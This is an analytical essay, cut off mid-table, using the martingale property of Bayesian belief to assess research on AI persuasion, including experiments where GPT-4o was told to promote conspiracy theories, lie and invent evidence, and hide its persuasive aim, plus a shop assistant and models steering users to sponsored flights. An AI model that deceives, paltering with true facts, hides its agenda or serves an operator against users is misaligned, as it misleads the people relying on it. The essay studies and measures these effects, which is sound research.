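A chatbot may get seemingly separate questions wrong for the same reason. If its training data predates a reform of tenancy law, for example, dozens of its answers may be wrong in the landlords' favour. Suppose the changes in belief on 100 questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.1. The standard error on the balanced set then rises from 0.024 to 0.079, about what 9 independent questions would give. Adding more questions with the same correlation cannot bring it below 0.076. The researcher should therefore allow for correlation in her standard errors, as Augenblick and Rabin did, and also draw questions from unrelated fields.

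Users can also share a mistaken prior. If a rumour has convinced most tenants that landlords usually lose, honest answers will raise their average belief that the landlord would win across many questions. Because these shifts all go in the same direction, they will look like stronger evidence of bias than they are.

In ordinary use, people choose their own questions, so the researcher can't set the share of true claims. Suppose tenants with the clearest claims to their deposits get them back without consulting anyone. Those who do consult the assistant may still think their landlords have a 50% chance of being in the right, when the landlords are right in 70% of these cases. An honest assistant with 80% accuracy will raise the tenants' average belief that the landlord is right by 0.2 × 0.36, or 0.072. If the tenants had allowed for the easy cases that never reach the assistant, they would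 have started at 0.7 and their average belief would not have changed.

The researcher could let people choose their questions but decide at random whether the assistant or a search engine answers them. Both groups would then have the same priors and the same share of true claims, but their drift could still differ because the two sources differ in accuracy. If the search engine is right 80% of the time and the assistant 90%, and users know this, the assistant will move them towards the landlords by 0.128 on average and the search engine by 0.072. To tell whether the extra 0.056 came from better answers or from a bias in the landlords' favour, she would have to check a sample of the answers against the leases.

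## Political persuasion experiments with language models

In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, researchers instructed language models to win people over to a political opinion. Average opinion moved a long way in the assigned direction. The researchers measured how strongly people agreed with opinions, not the probabilities they gave to propositions, so this shift does not by itself show a violation of the martingale property, although it resembles the kind of drift that the property rules out.

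### Nineteen models and 707 opinions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 models in three experiments with UK adults. The abstract gives the sample size as 76,977, but this is the number of responses. They came from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. Because people gave fewer than two responses each on average, the repetition makes little difference to the precision of the main results.

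The researchers randomly assigned each participant a political stance. Participants rated their agreement with it on three scales from 0 to 100, explained their views in writing, chatted with a model, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers wrote the stance into the model's instructions, along with one of eight persuasion strategies, so neither the participant nor the model chose which side the model would take. The 707 stances were politically balanced. GPT-4o wrote about half of them, with two liberal and two conservative stances on each of 90 topics, and the researchers then screened these.

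A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the two groups' mean final ratings, adjusted for initial ratings. The effect averaged 9.4 points across all conditions, and 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed with the stance. One month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

The size of the model mattered less than its later training. Using ten times as much computing power in the initial training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, which are probably the same size but were trained differently after that stage, differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade the user most. Sending the draft this model ranked highest added 2.3 points for open-source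 models, up from 7.3, but only 0.6 for commercial ones. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion.

The most effective strategy was instructing the model to supply facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the user's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model personal information about the user added only 0.4 points.

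The more persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. An AI fact-checker rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professionals. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply facts raised the number of claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25, but lowered the accurate share from 78% to 62%. In the conditions that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, the persuasive effect was 15.9 points overall and about 26 points among people who had initially disagreed, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

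The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When told to make facts up, one model made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. How far a model shifts people's views is therefore a poor measure of how much it misinforms them.

### Debaters and canvassers

A shift of nine points is easier to interpret if we know what a human arguing for the same opinion would achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, the first three of which measured opinions. Participants chatted by text with a person or a model, without being told which, about one of ten UK policy stances. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. All of the models were instructed to supply information.

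| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten stances, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

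The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants rarely noticed errors, and their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05).

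In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 of these participants for their opinions again. Among the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Petitions and donations

In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

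In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions, such as the Electoral Reform Society's "Seats in parliament should match how we vote". A signature counted only if the participant entered her name and email address on a separate site. A persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

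The conditions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Providing information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Its effect on signing was 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the techniques.

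These correlations are imprecise because there were so few conditions; even a true value of about 0.5 for the first one is compatible with the data. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. As in the prosecutor example, people who are already close to acting are the easiest to sway. A researcher who measured only average opinion would underestimate this influence.

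### The results as a martingale test

To read the opinion experiments as a test, suppose for now that a rating of 60 means a probability of 0.6. The null hypothesis is that participants update by Bayes' rule and have correct expectations about what the chatbot will say. The test then goes as follows:

1. Score every rating so that a higher number means more agreement with the side the model argues for. Under the null hypothesis, the mean rating after a conversation should equal the mean rating before it, provided that the assigned sides aren't mostly the ones the evidence supports.
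2. Use the control group to find out how ratings would have changed without persuasion. People may answer differently the second time they see a question, or drift back from an extreme first answer. A control group that chats about something neutral also shows how ratings change after several minutes with a friendly chatbot.
3. Subtract the control group's mean final rating from the other group's. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the null hypothesis predicts a difference of zero, apart from sampling error.
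4. Compare the observed difference with its standard error. In the contest with experts, even the random online workers' effect of 4.7 points was more than six standard errors from zero.

This test strongly rejects the null hypothesis. If we also assume that participants were Bayesians with mistaken expectations about what the chatbot would say, a drift of 9.4 points means that they misplaced at least 9.4% of their probability over its possible messages.

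Honest information would raise average agreement if the facts favoured the assigned stances, but the balance of stances makes this explanation less likely. The facts may favour the assigned side on some issues, but they are unlikely to favour both the liberal and the conservative stances across 707 opinions. The stances weren't exact opposites, though, so both sides could sometimes be right. The contest with experts is a weaker test of this explanation, even though the AI's effect was larger. Its ten stances were those the debaters expected to argue most persuasively, and a position may be easy to argue because the evidence supports it.

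But the balance also makes the drift easy to miss. If a researcher scored the same ratings from left to right, they would rise for conservative stances and fall for liberal ones, and the average change would be close to zero. To detect the drift, she has to know which side each model was told to take.

The follow-up provides a second test. Ratings rose by 12.9 points and later fell by 11, relative to the control group. A Bayesian who remembered everything she had learned could not have expected this fall. Anyone who thinks participants simply learned something during the conversation has to explain why most of the change disappeared. They may have forgotten the arguments, in which case the martingale property no longer applies, because it assumes that people retain their information. They may have come across good counterarguments later, or their ratings straight after the conversation may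 have exaggerated how much they had changed their minds.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please the researchers. This is a good reason to doubt those explanations for the 1.9 points that remained, but only a weak reason to doubt them for the 11 points that disappeared.

### Agreement is not a probability

The test's weakest assumption is that ratings can be treated as probabilities. Someone who gives "Seats in parliament should match how we vote" a rating of 60 may be fairly confident that it is right. Or she may be certain that she supports it mildly, or want a compromise between the present system and a proportional one. No future event will show whether the statement is right. Philosophers disagree about whether such statements can be true or false, and if they can't, there is no probability for her rating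 to represent.

The martingale property applies not only to probabilities but also to a person's estimate of any fixed quantity, such as how much good a policy would do. If her rating of the policy rose in direct proportion to that estimate, the average rating should stay the same. But this requires her to use the scale evenly and to keep the same idea of what counts as good.

Suppose a participant thinks there is a 50% chance that electoral reform would work. She rates it 80 when she thinks the chance is at least 60%, 20 when she thinks it is 40% or less, and 50 in between. A model arguing for reform selects true facts that raise her estimate to 60% five times in six and lower it to 0% otherwise. A model arguing against reform selects facts that lower her estimate to 40% five times in six and raise it to 100% otherwise. She knows how each model selects its facts.

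| Model's side | Average probability afterwards | Average rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| For reform | 5/6 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0 = 0.5 | 5/6 × 80 + 1/6 × 20 = 70 |
| Against reform | 5/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 1 = 0.5 | 5/6 × 20 + 1/6 × 80 = 30 |

Each model moves her average rating 20 points towards its own side without changing her average belief. It uses the prosecutor's method, with jumps in the rating in place of a verdict. Real ratings probably don't jump this much, especially when researchers average three of them, so uneven use of the scale is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But we can't tell from the ratings alone how much of the effect it explains.

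Ratings can also change because values change. Suppose another participant gives a probability of 0.9 that reform would make parliament more representative and 0.3 that governments would remain stable. If she cares equally about both, and her rating is the weighted average of the two probabilities, it is 60. If a chatbot persuades her to give representation a weight of 60% instead of 50%, her rating rises to 66, even though neither probability has changed. Bayes' rule can't be used to judge whether she should have changed the weights.

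The experiments give some reason to think that facts mattered more than values. Moral appeals did worse than the plain instruction, and the number of factual claims predicted persuasion well. In the contest with experts, it accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect between conditions. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may treat many arguments as a sign of a strong case. If so, participants could have changed their ratings without believing any particular claim. The experiments mainly measured agreement and behaviour, so they don't show how much each participant's factual beliefs changed.

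### What participants expected from the chatbot

Even if the ratings were probabilities, the martingale test would also require participants to have correct expectations about the chatbot. In the *Science* experiments, the consent form mentioned that participants might talk with an AI, and the debriefing came at the end. In the petition experiments, the models had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone.

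A participant who didn't know about the chatbot's instructions could reasonably have taken it for an impartial adviser. Suppose she starts at 0.5, thinks the chatbot is equally likely to argue for either side, and would move 9.4 points toward whichever side it argued for. If it always argues for the assigned side, her belief will move 9.4 points toward that side, the average effect in the *Science* experiments, even though she follows Bayes' rule exactly.

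Nature Asia (2025) describes a related set of experiments by Lin and colleagues in which participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the results still suggested that AI models can sway people's political views. But someone who knows which side a chatbot will take can still be wrong about how many facts it will produce or how many of them will be true. A person who expects the three or four arguments that a friend might offer, and instead gets 25 in nine minutes, may reasonably conclude that the case is unusually strong. Her mistake would be about chatbots, which can produce 25 arguments as easily as four.

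### What a better experiment would measure

Researchers could keep most of this design and add three measurements.

The most important measure is participants' probabilities for checkable factual claims. For a petition to let asylum seekers work, one claim might be that most applicants wait more than a year for a decision. Participants would give a probability before and after the conversation, be paid for accuracy, and rate their agreement with the petition as before. If their agreement rose by 10 points but their probabilities stayed the same, the rise would probably be due to their values, how they used the scale or a wish to please.

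The researchers would have to choose these claims before the conversations. The list should include true and false claims that favour each side, weighted as in the previous section. If participants become more confident in false claims that favour the assigned side, or less confident in true claims that favour the other side, honest information is a poor explanation for the change.

The researchers should also ask participants beforehand how reliable they expect the chatbot to be, for example how likely it is to argue for each side, what share of its claims will be accurate, and whether it will mention facts that weaken its case. The researchers know the model's instructions and can estimate its accuracy, so they can check these expectations. They could also give the correct figures to a random half of the participants to see how much of the drift comes from mistaken expectations.

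Finally, participants could forecast their final probabilities, as in Bohren and Hauser's test, and also their final ratings. Forecasts of ratings are useful because people can foresee a change in their values even when the opinion they are rating is neither true nor false. If a participant says, "I'm at 50 now, but the model will talk me up to 60," researchers learn that she expects to be persuaded, which her two ratings alone would not show. They still couldn't conclude that she was irrational, because the martingale property doesn't determine whether she ought to resist a change in her values that she foresees.

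The existing samples are probably large enough for these tests. With about 1,000 conversations per group of human persuaders, the standard error in the contest with experts was around 0.7 points. Even if probabilities were twice as noisy as ratings, a drift of 5 points would be more than three standard errors from zero, as long as the researchers asked about enough unrelated claims.

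## A chatbot arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Experiments on conspiracy theories come closer to a proper martingale test than the persuasion experiments do. Participants state how confident they are that a factual claim is true, and researchers can usually check the claim. Political opinions can't be checked this way, which limits what the persuasion experiments show about belief.

The best-known early experiments tried only to talk people out of conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory chat with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo for an average of 8.4 minutes. The model argued against the theory with some participants and discussed something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats, with a control group. On a scale from 0 to 100,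 belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the conversation.

A drift of this size would fail a martingale test, but that failure is weak evidence against the chatbot. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims true and the other misleading, and people who believe false theories should lose confidence when they hear accurate facts. The experiments couldn't show what would happen if a chatbot's operator wanted people to believe the theories.

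### Two assigned sides

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot arguing for and against conspiracy theories. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI tool condensed the description into a single statement. Participants then rated their confidence in the statement on a slider from 0% ("Definitely false") to 100% ("Definitely true"). The researchers kept only those who answered between 25% and 75%. In the first experiment, average confidence was 55%.

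The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of two groups. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue for the theory in the promoting group and against it in the debunking group. Participants knew beforehand that they would chat with an AI assistant and that the conversation would end after ten of their messages. As the paper describes it, the researchers didn't tell them that the assistant would take a side. After the chat, participants used the same slider again.

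The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed, and its instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence. The second used the standard model with almost the same instructions. In the third, the standard model had to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. The last column of the table gives each arm equal weight.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | Average of the two |
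|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, may lie | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | +0.8 |
| Standard, may lie | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | −0.5 |
| Standard, accurate arguments only | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | −3.2 |

OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference in the second experiment. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, the same share as the version without safeguards. A fourth experiment, which brought the total to 3,996 participants, included models newer than GPT-4o. One of them, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories.

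### What a participant could not foresee

The 13.6-point rise in the promoting arm does not by itself violate the martingale property. Before the conversation, a participant doesn't know which side the assistant will take, so the property constrains only her average final belief across both sides. She can expect to end up near 69 if the assistant argues for the theory, provided she also expects to end up well below 55 if it argues against it.

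The researcher can predict which way she will move because he knows her arm, just as the tenancy lawyer could foresee the doubter's change of mind. For the first experiment, the average that the martingale property does constrain is

mean drift = ½ × 13.6 + ½ × (−12.1) = 0.75 points

Using equal weights assumes that participants thought the assistant was equally likely to argue for either side. Nobody asked them what they expected, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one for people who were unsure about the theory.

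Costello and colleagues report that the two shifts differ in size by 1.53 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.95 to 4.01. The pooled drift is half of that difference, so its interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.0. In the second experiment, the same calculation gives an interval from −1.8 to 0.8. Both drift intervals include zero.

The pooled average is less certain than these intervals suggest, because the experiments had no control group. The researchers left one out because belief had barely changed in earlier control groups. Any other influences on the ratings would have affected both arms alike, so they wouldn't bias the comparison between arms, but they would have shifted the pooled average. In the 2024 experiments of Costello and colleagues, belief in the control groups fell by 1% and 3%. The same percentage falls from 55 would be 0.6 to 1.6 points, about as large as the pooled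 drift.

The pooled drift in the third experiment is about four standard errors from zero, so the pooled test flags the assistant that had to be accurate but neither of the two that were allowed to lie.

### Why a pooled drift near zero doesn't clear the assistant

Suppose a participant knew that a coin toss had decided which side the assistant would take. The assistant would be as likely to argue for a true theory as for a false one, so she could learn nothing about the truth from which side it took. If she had no other way to judge the theory, she should stay at 55 whichever side she heard. The actual participants ended at about 69 or 43, depending on which side they heard.

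A Bayesian who started at 55 would make those changes if she believed that the assistant argued for 59% of true theories and only 33% of false ones. She would then expect it to argue for 47% of the theories she was unsure about, when it actually argued for 50%. By the drift identity, her mean drift would be

(0.50 − 0.47) × (0.69 − 0.43) ≈ 0.008, or 0.8 points

The pooled average therefore reflects only her small mistake about how often the assistant argues for theories, not her much larger mistake of thinking that the side it argues depends on whether the theory is true. Measuring excess movement wouldn't help either, because a uniform push produces almost none when the mean prior is as close to 0.5 as it was here.

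People do seem to discount a persuader when they know its purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (August 2026) tested the effect of telling people about a chatbot that argues for a policy. Some participants saw a card that identified the chatbot as an AI, and others saw the same card with added information about its persuasive purpose and practices. The added information reduced the chatbot's effect. Participants who had read it argued back more and rated the conversation 0.6 points more manipulative on a 7-point scale. They also wrote slightly more messages than the control group, so they had not simply lost interest.

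Learning that the chatbot had an agenda, as those participants did, is different from learning that its side was chosen at random. If Costello and colleagues had told participants about the random assignment, the martingale property would have constrained each arm separately. A participant would have discovered her arm as soon as the chatbot began to argue, and would have known that this was no reason to change her mind. The 13.6-point rise in the promoting arm would then have been much harder to reconcile with Bayesian updating.

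### If true claims attract better arguments

The coin determines which side the assistant takes, but not how good its arguments are. The assistant may be able to make a strong case more often when its side is right. If so, a listener who knows about the coin shouldn't treat the choice of side as evidence, but should still learn something from the quality of the arguments.

Suppose she starts at 0.5 and knows that the assistant makes a strong case 80% of the time if its side is right and 40% of the time if its side is wrong. The rest of the time, it makes a weak case.

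| Assistant argues | Belief after a strong case | Belief after a weak case | Average belief if the theory is false | Average belief if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the theory | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Against the theory | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

A strong case for the theory should raise her belief, even if the theory is false. But when the assistant argues for a false theory, it will make a weak case 60% of the time, and each weak case should lower her belief by more than a strong one raises it. Across many false theories, her average belief should fall in both arms. Most of the theories here were false, so better arguments for true claims can't justify an average rise in the promoting arm.

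The evidence that language models have such an advantage is also thin. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares how persuasive people and models are when they argue for true and false claims. True claims had an advantage only among participants who were initially confident, and only in conversations, not when participants merely saw a hint. In its fourth experiment, the advantage was significant for human persuaders but not for language models. Costello and colleagues chose people who were not confident, so the small difference between their first two pairs of arms fits this pattern.

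### Comparing the arms

In the first experiment, the two arms ended 25.7 points further apart than they began. Random assignment gave both arms about the same share of true theories, so the assistant's instructions must have caused this gap. This conclusion requires no assumptions about how participants update their beliefs or what they expected.

To judge whether either arm was misled, he also has to know which theories are true. Costello and colleagues had an AI fact-checker with web access score the accuracy of every participant's theory from 0 to 100. They count theories scoring below 40 as false and those scoring 60 or above as true. By that standard, 91% were false and only 2% were true. The debunking arm therefore moved towards the truth and the promoting arm away from it.

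Honest learning is a good explanation for the results in the debunking arm. Belief fell by 11 to 13 points in all three experiments, whether or not the assistant was allowed to lie, so lies apparently added little. Other work also supports this explanation. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, varied the debunking conversations in eight ways and found that the effect survived most of the changes. Rani and colleagues' review of this research reports that the effect disappeared when the chatbot was told to persuade people without presenting counterevidence, whereas it should have persisted if it came mainly from flattery or pressure.

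The rise in belief in the promoting arm has a different explanation, and false claims are part of it. In the second experiment, the fact-checker rated 23% of the claims in promoting conversations as false, compared with 4.5% in debunking ones. The instruction to be accurate cut the share in promoting conversations to 6%, and the average rise in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. People who mistake an invented document for a real one may be updating sensibly on the evidence they think they have, but that evidence is false, and Briggs's restricted version of the reflection principle excludes such cases.

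Some of the fall from 11.9 to 4.6 came from the model changing sides. An earlier version of the paper reports that under the accuracy instruction, the model didn't really argue for the theory in about 15% of promoting conversations. In many of these it began by supporting the theory and ended up arguing against it as it listed accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the researchers compared only theories that the model would argue both for and against, debunking still had the larger effect, but by 3.2 points instead of about 6.

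The assistant also didn't need falsehoods to promote a theory. When it argued for a theory, belief rose by 8 to 13 points in the three experiments even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Those conversations may have been about theories with more suggestive facts behind them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy. But the result fits what Costello and colleagues call paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The letting agency's assistant did the same by always looking for the cleaning clause, except that its tenants knew how it chose its facts.

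Participants' impressions of the assistants would not have shown which one was misleading. In the first experiment, they rated the promoting assistant as more collaborative than the debunking one, and said it gave stronger arguments and more information that was new to them. They rated the two as about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI also rose more after a conversation that promoted a conspiracy theory. The researchers suggest that the promoting assistant may have seemed more agreeable because participants had picked theories they already found partly credible.

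The averages also don't show how the changes were distributed. Debunking moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while promoting moved only 7% that far and more often produced small changes. An assistant can thus persuade many people that a theory might be partly true, and persuade a smaller number to abandon one, without either effect appearing in the pooled mean.

### The corrective conversation

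After their second rating, participants in the promoting arm read that the assistant might have given them false or misleading information. They then chatted with another AI assistant that had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the first assistant's instructions. Its task was to identify and correct each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell 19.2 points from the second rating and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it fell 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

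A participant who learned only that the first conversation was worthless as evidence should have gone back to her original belief. To believe the theory less than she had at the start, she needed a new reason to doubt it, and the corrections could have given her one. But participants learned about the deception and received the corrections together, so the results can't show how much each contributed. A comparison with a group told only about the deception would separate the two effects.

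The correction also changes the result of the pooled test. If we count the promoting arm's belief after the correction and the debunking arm's belief after its only conversation, the pooled average in the first experiment fell by

½ × 5.8 + ½ × 12.1 ≈ 9 points

The test showed no drift when half of the participants had just been misled, but a large drift after everyone had heard the case against their theory.

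### Checking beliefs against the truth

A researcher who knows the truth can test directly whether a conversation made people's beliefs more accurate, for example by checking calibration. Of the theories that people rated at about 69% after hearing them promoted, not much more than 9% can be true, even if every theory that the fact-checker left unclassified was true. But the participants were already badly calibrated before the conversation, when they gave the same theories an average of 55%. The researcher therefore has to compare their accuracy before and after the conversation to learn how the assistant affected it.

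A common measure of accuracy is the squared difference between a person's belief and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. For a rough calculation, suppose that all the theories are false, that everyone starts at 0.55, and that everyone in an arm moves by that arm's average. The squared error is 0.303 before the conversation. Afterwards it is as follows:

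| Version of GPT-4o | After arguing for | After arguing against | Average of the two | Change from 0.303 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, may lie | 0.471 | 0.184 | 0.327 | +0.025 |
| Standard, may lie | 0.448 | 0.177 | 0.312 | +0.010 |
| Standard, accurate arguments only | 0.355 | 0.194 | 0.274 | −0.028 |

The two assistants that passed the pooled test made beliefs less accurate on average, while the one that failed it made them more accurate. The gains and losses in accuracy don't cancel in the first two rows because squaring gives more weight to large errors. Moving one person from 0.55 to 0.69 on a false claim reduces accuracy more than moving another from 0.55 to 0.43 increases it.

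The pooled average is also more informative when we know the truth. Participants in the first experiment changed their minds by enough that, if they had correctly understood the assistant, its answers would have removed about 7% of their uncertainty. By the formula for drift towards the truth, their average should also have moved about 7% of the way from 55 to 0, a fall of nearly 4 points. It instead rose by 0.8 points, and the confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 0.5. Because nearly all of the theories were false, a pooled drift of about zero is a sign that something was wrong.

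An assistant that talked people out of every claim, true or false, would score well on a test made up mostly of false claims. The 2024 experiments of Costello and colleagues give little evidence on whether debunking also weakens true beliefs. In 1.2% of cases, about 26 people, the participant had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The estimated effect of debunking on belief in these theories was a rise of 6.5 points, with an interval from −39 to +52. The sample is too small to show that an assistant leaves true beliefs intact.

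Quiz questions make it easier to include enough true and false answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), persuaders tried to steer quiz takers towards the correct answer or a wrong one, while a control group took the quiz alone. Both human persuaders and the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised accuracy when they argued for correct answers and lowered it when they argued for wrong ones. Deceptive human persuaders reduced the share of correct answers to 62.4%, 7.8 percentage points below the control group. Claude was more persuasive than the humans in both directions. Because the researchers knew the correct answers, they could measure the drop in accuracy without modelling anyone's beliefs.

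Many of the questions that people bring to a chatbot have no answer key yet. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran debunking conversations 3 to 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 6 to 8 days after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants' belief in their own theories fell by about 7 points more than in a group that chatted about something else, and by about 6 points more than in a group that read a list of the facts then available.

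Something besides those facts must therefore have changed people's beliefs. In the conversations about Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on evidence than it did with older theories and more often urged people to be cautious until more was known. A lack of information can be a good reason to lower one's confidence in a conspiracy theory, and it is an equally good reason not to accept an official account too soon. These conversations produced no significant rise in trust in the official explanation, which is consistent with honest advice to be cautious. But researchers could not have checked the participants' new beliefs against the truth that week, because investigators had not yet established it.

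## Users who misjudge a source's reliability or agenda

A large enough drift in users' average belief can show that they have misjudged an assistant, even before anyone can check its claims. An honest source can raise that average only by a limited amount, even if every claim it confirms turns out to be true.

### An assistant that says "yes" nine times in ten

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that tells customers whether a product will last five years. Customers start at 0.5 and think the assistant is right 80% of the time, about good and bad products alike. A "yes" therefore takes them to 0.8 and a "no" to 0.2. In fact the assistant says "yes" 90% of the time, whether or not the product will last, so

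mean belief = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The drift is 0.24. An honest assistant with 80% accuracy would say "yes" at most 80% of the time, and only if every product lasts. The mean belief would then be 0.68, as it was for the tenants who asked about the deposit cap, so the drift could be at most 0.18. Because the actual drift is larger, the researcher can reject this explanation without waiting five years to see which products break.

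If customers start at 0.5 and believe the accuracy is a, the limit is

largest honest drift = (a − 0.5) × (2a − 1)

The first factor is the surplus of "yes" answers over the half that customers expected, and the second is the gap between their two possible posteriors. The limit is 0.18 if customers believe the assistant is 80% accurate and 0.32 if they believe it is 90% accurate, so the researcher has to know which accuracy they assume. If customers update by Bayes' rule, the researcher can infer this from their reported beliefs, because only someone who thinks the assistant is 80% accurate moves from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2. The limit also depends on the prior. Customers who start at 0.9 can drift by at most 0.017 with an honest assistant, but this assistant moves them by 0.045.

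A drift above the limit doesn't show that customers overrate the assistant. If every product lasts, an honest assistant that is 90% accurate will also say "yes" 90% of the time and produce a drift of 0.24, even though those customers underrate it. Customers may also overrate an assistant whose drift is below the limit. One that says "yes" 75% of the time regardless of the facts produces a drift of only 0.15, although its answers are worthless. To detect this, the researcher needs to know roughly how many products last. If half do, an honest assistant would produce no drift, so a drift of 0.15 would reveal the problem.

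The test also needs many products. If every customer who asks about a product gets the same answer, the difference between 0.24 and 0.18 is two standard errors with 64 products and three with 144.

All of this assumes that customers expected only a "yes" or a "no". Suppose they thought the assistant would find decisive proof of a defect in 60% of the products that won't last. Their posteriors could still be 0.8 after a "yes" and 0.2 after a "no" if they thought it would say "yes" to 96% of lasting products and 24% of the others. An honest assistant that worked this way would produce a drift of 0.276 if every product lasted, so the observed 0.24 would no longer be suspicious. As in Molavi's theorem, a signal that customers thought possible but never received can explain the drift.

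Real assistants can behave like the shop's assistant. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study of 23 leading models, in which most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much after only mild encouragement from their operator.

### Customers who are partly suspicious

Few customers trust a shop's assistant completely. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, study people who have heard how a source works but suspect that it may work some other way. Such a person updates by Bayes' rule on a mixture of the two:

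source as she sees it = τ × stated source + (1 − τ) × suspected source

Here τ is her trust, a number between 0 and 1, and each source is a list of how often each answer occurs when the claim is true and when it is false. Noor and Yang derive the formula from conditions on a person's choices. They start with five conditions that together amount to Bayesian updating on the stated source, then drop one. The other four, plus a small addition that makes the suspected source a complete list, imply the mixture.

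They drop the condition that only the ratio of the likelihoods matters. Suppose a relative and an acquaintance are each ten times as likely to text you for money when they need it as when they don't, but the acquaintance would hardly ever ask in either case. If you were sure who had sent the text, the two requests would be equally good evidence of need. But an acquaintance's request is so unlikely that a scam becomes the better explanation.

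Noor and Yang assume that the signals really come from the stated source, so the person's suspicion is a mistake. By the drift identity,

mean drift = (1 − τ) × (stated "yes" rate − suspected "yes" rate) × (posterior after "yes" − posterior after "no")

Both "yes" rates are averages over true and false claims, weighted by the person's prior, so the formula also assumes that she is calibrated.

The shop's customers have the opposite problem, since the answers come from the source they ought to suspect. The same algebra then gives

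mean drift = τ × (suspected "yes" rate − stated "yes" rate) × (posterior after "yes" − posterior after "no")

The table applies this to customers who start at 0.5 and are unsure whether the assistant is honest and 80% accurate or says "yes" 90% of the time regardless of the facts. The last column gives the most their beliefs could drift if the assistant worked as they thought and every product lasted.

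| Trust in the assistant | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" | Drift with the shop's assistant | Largest honest drift |
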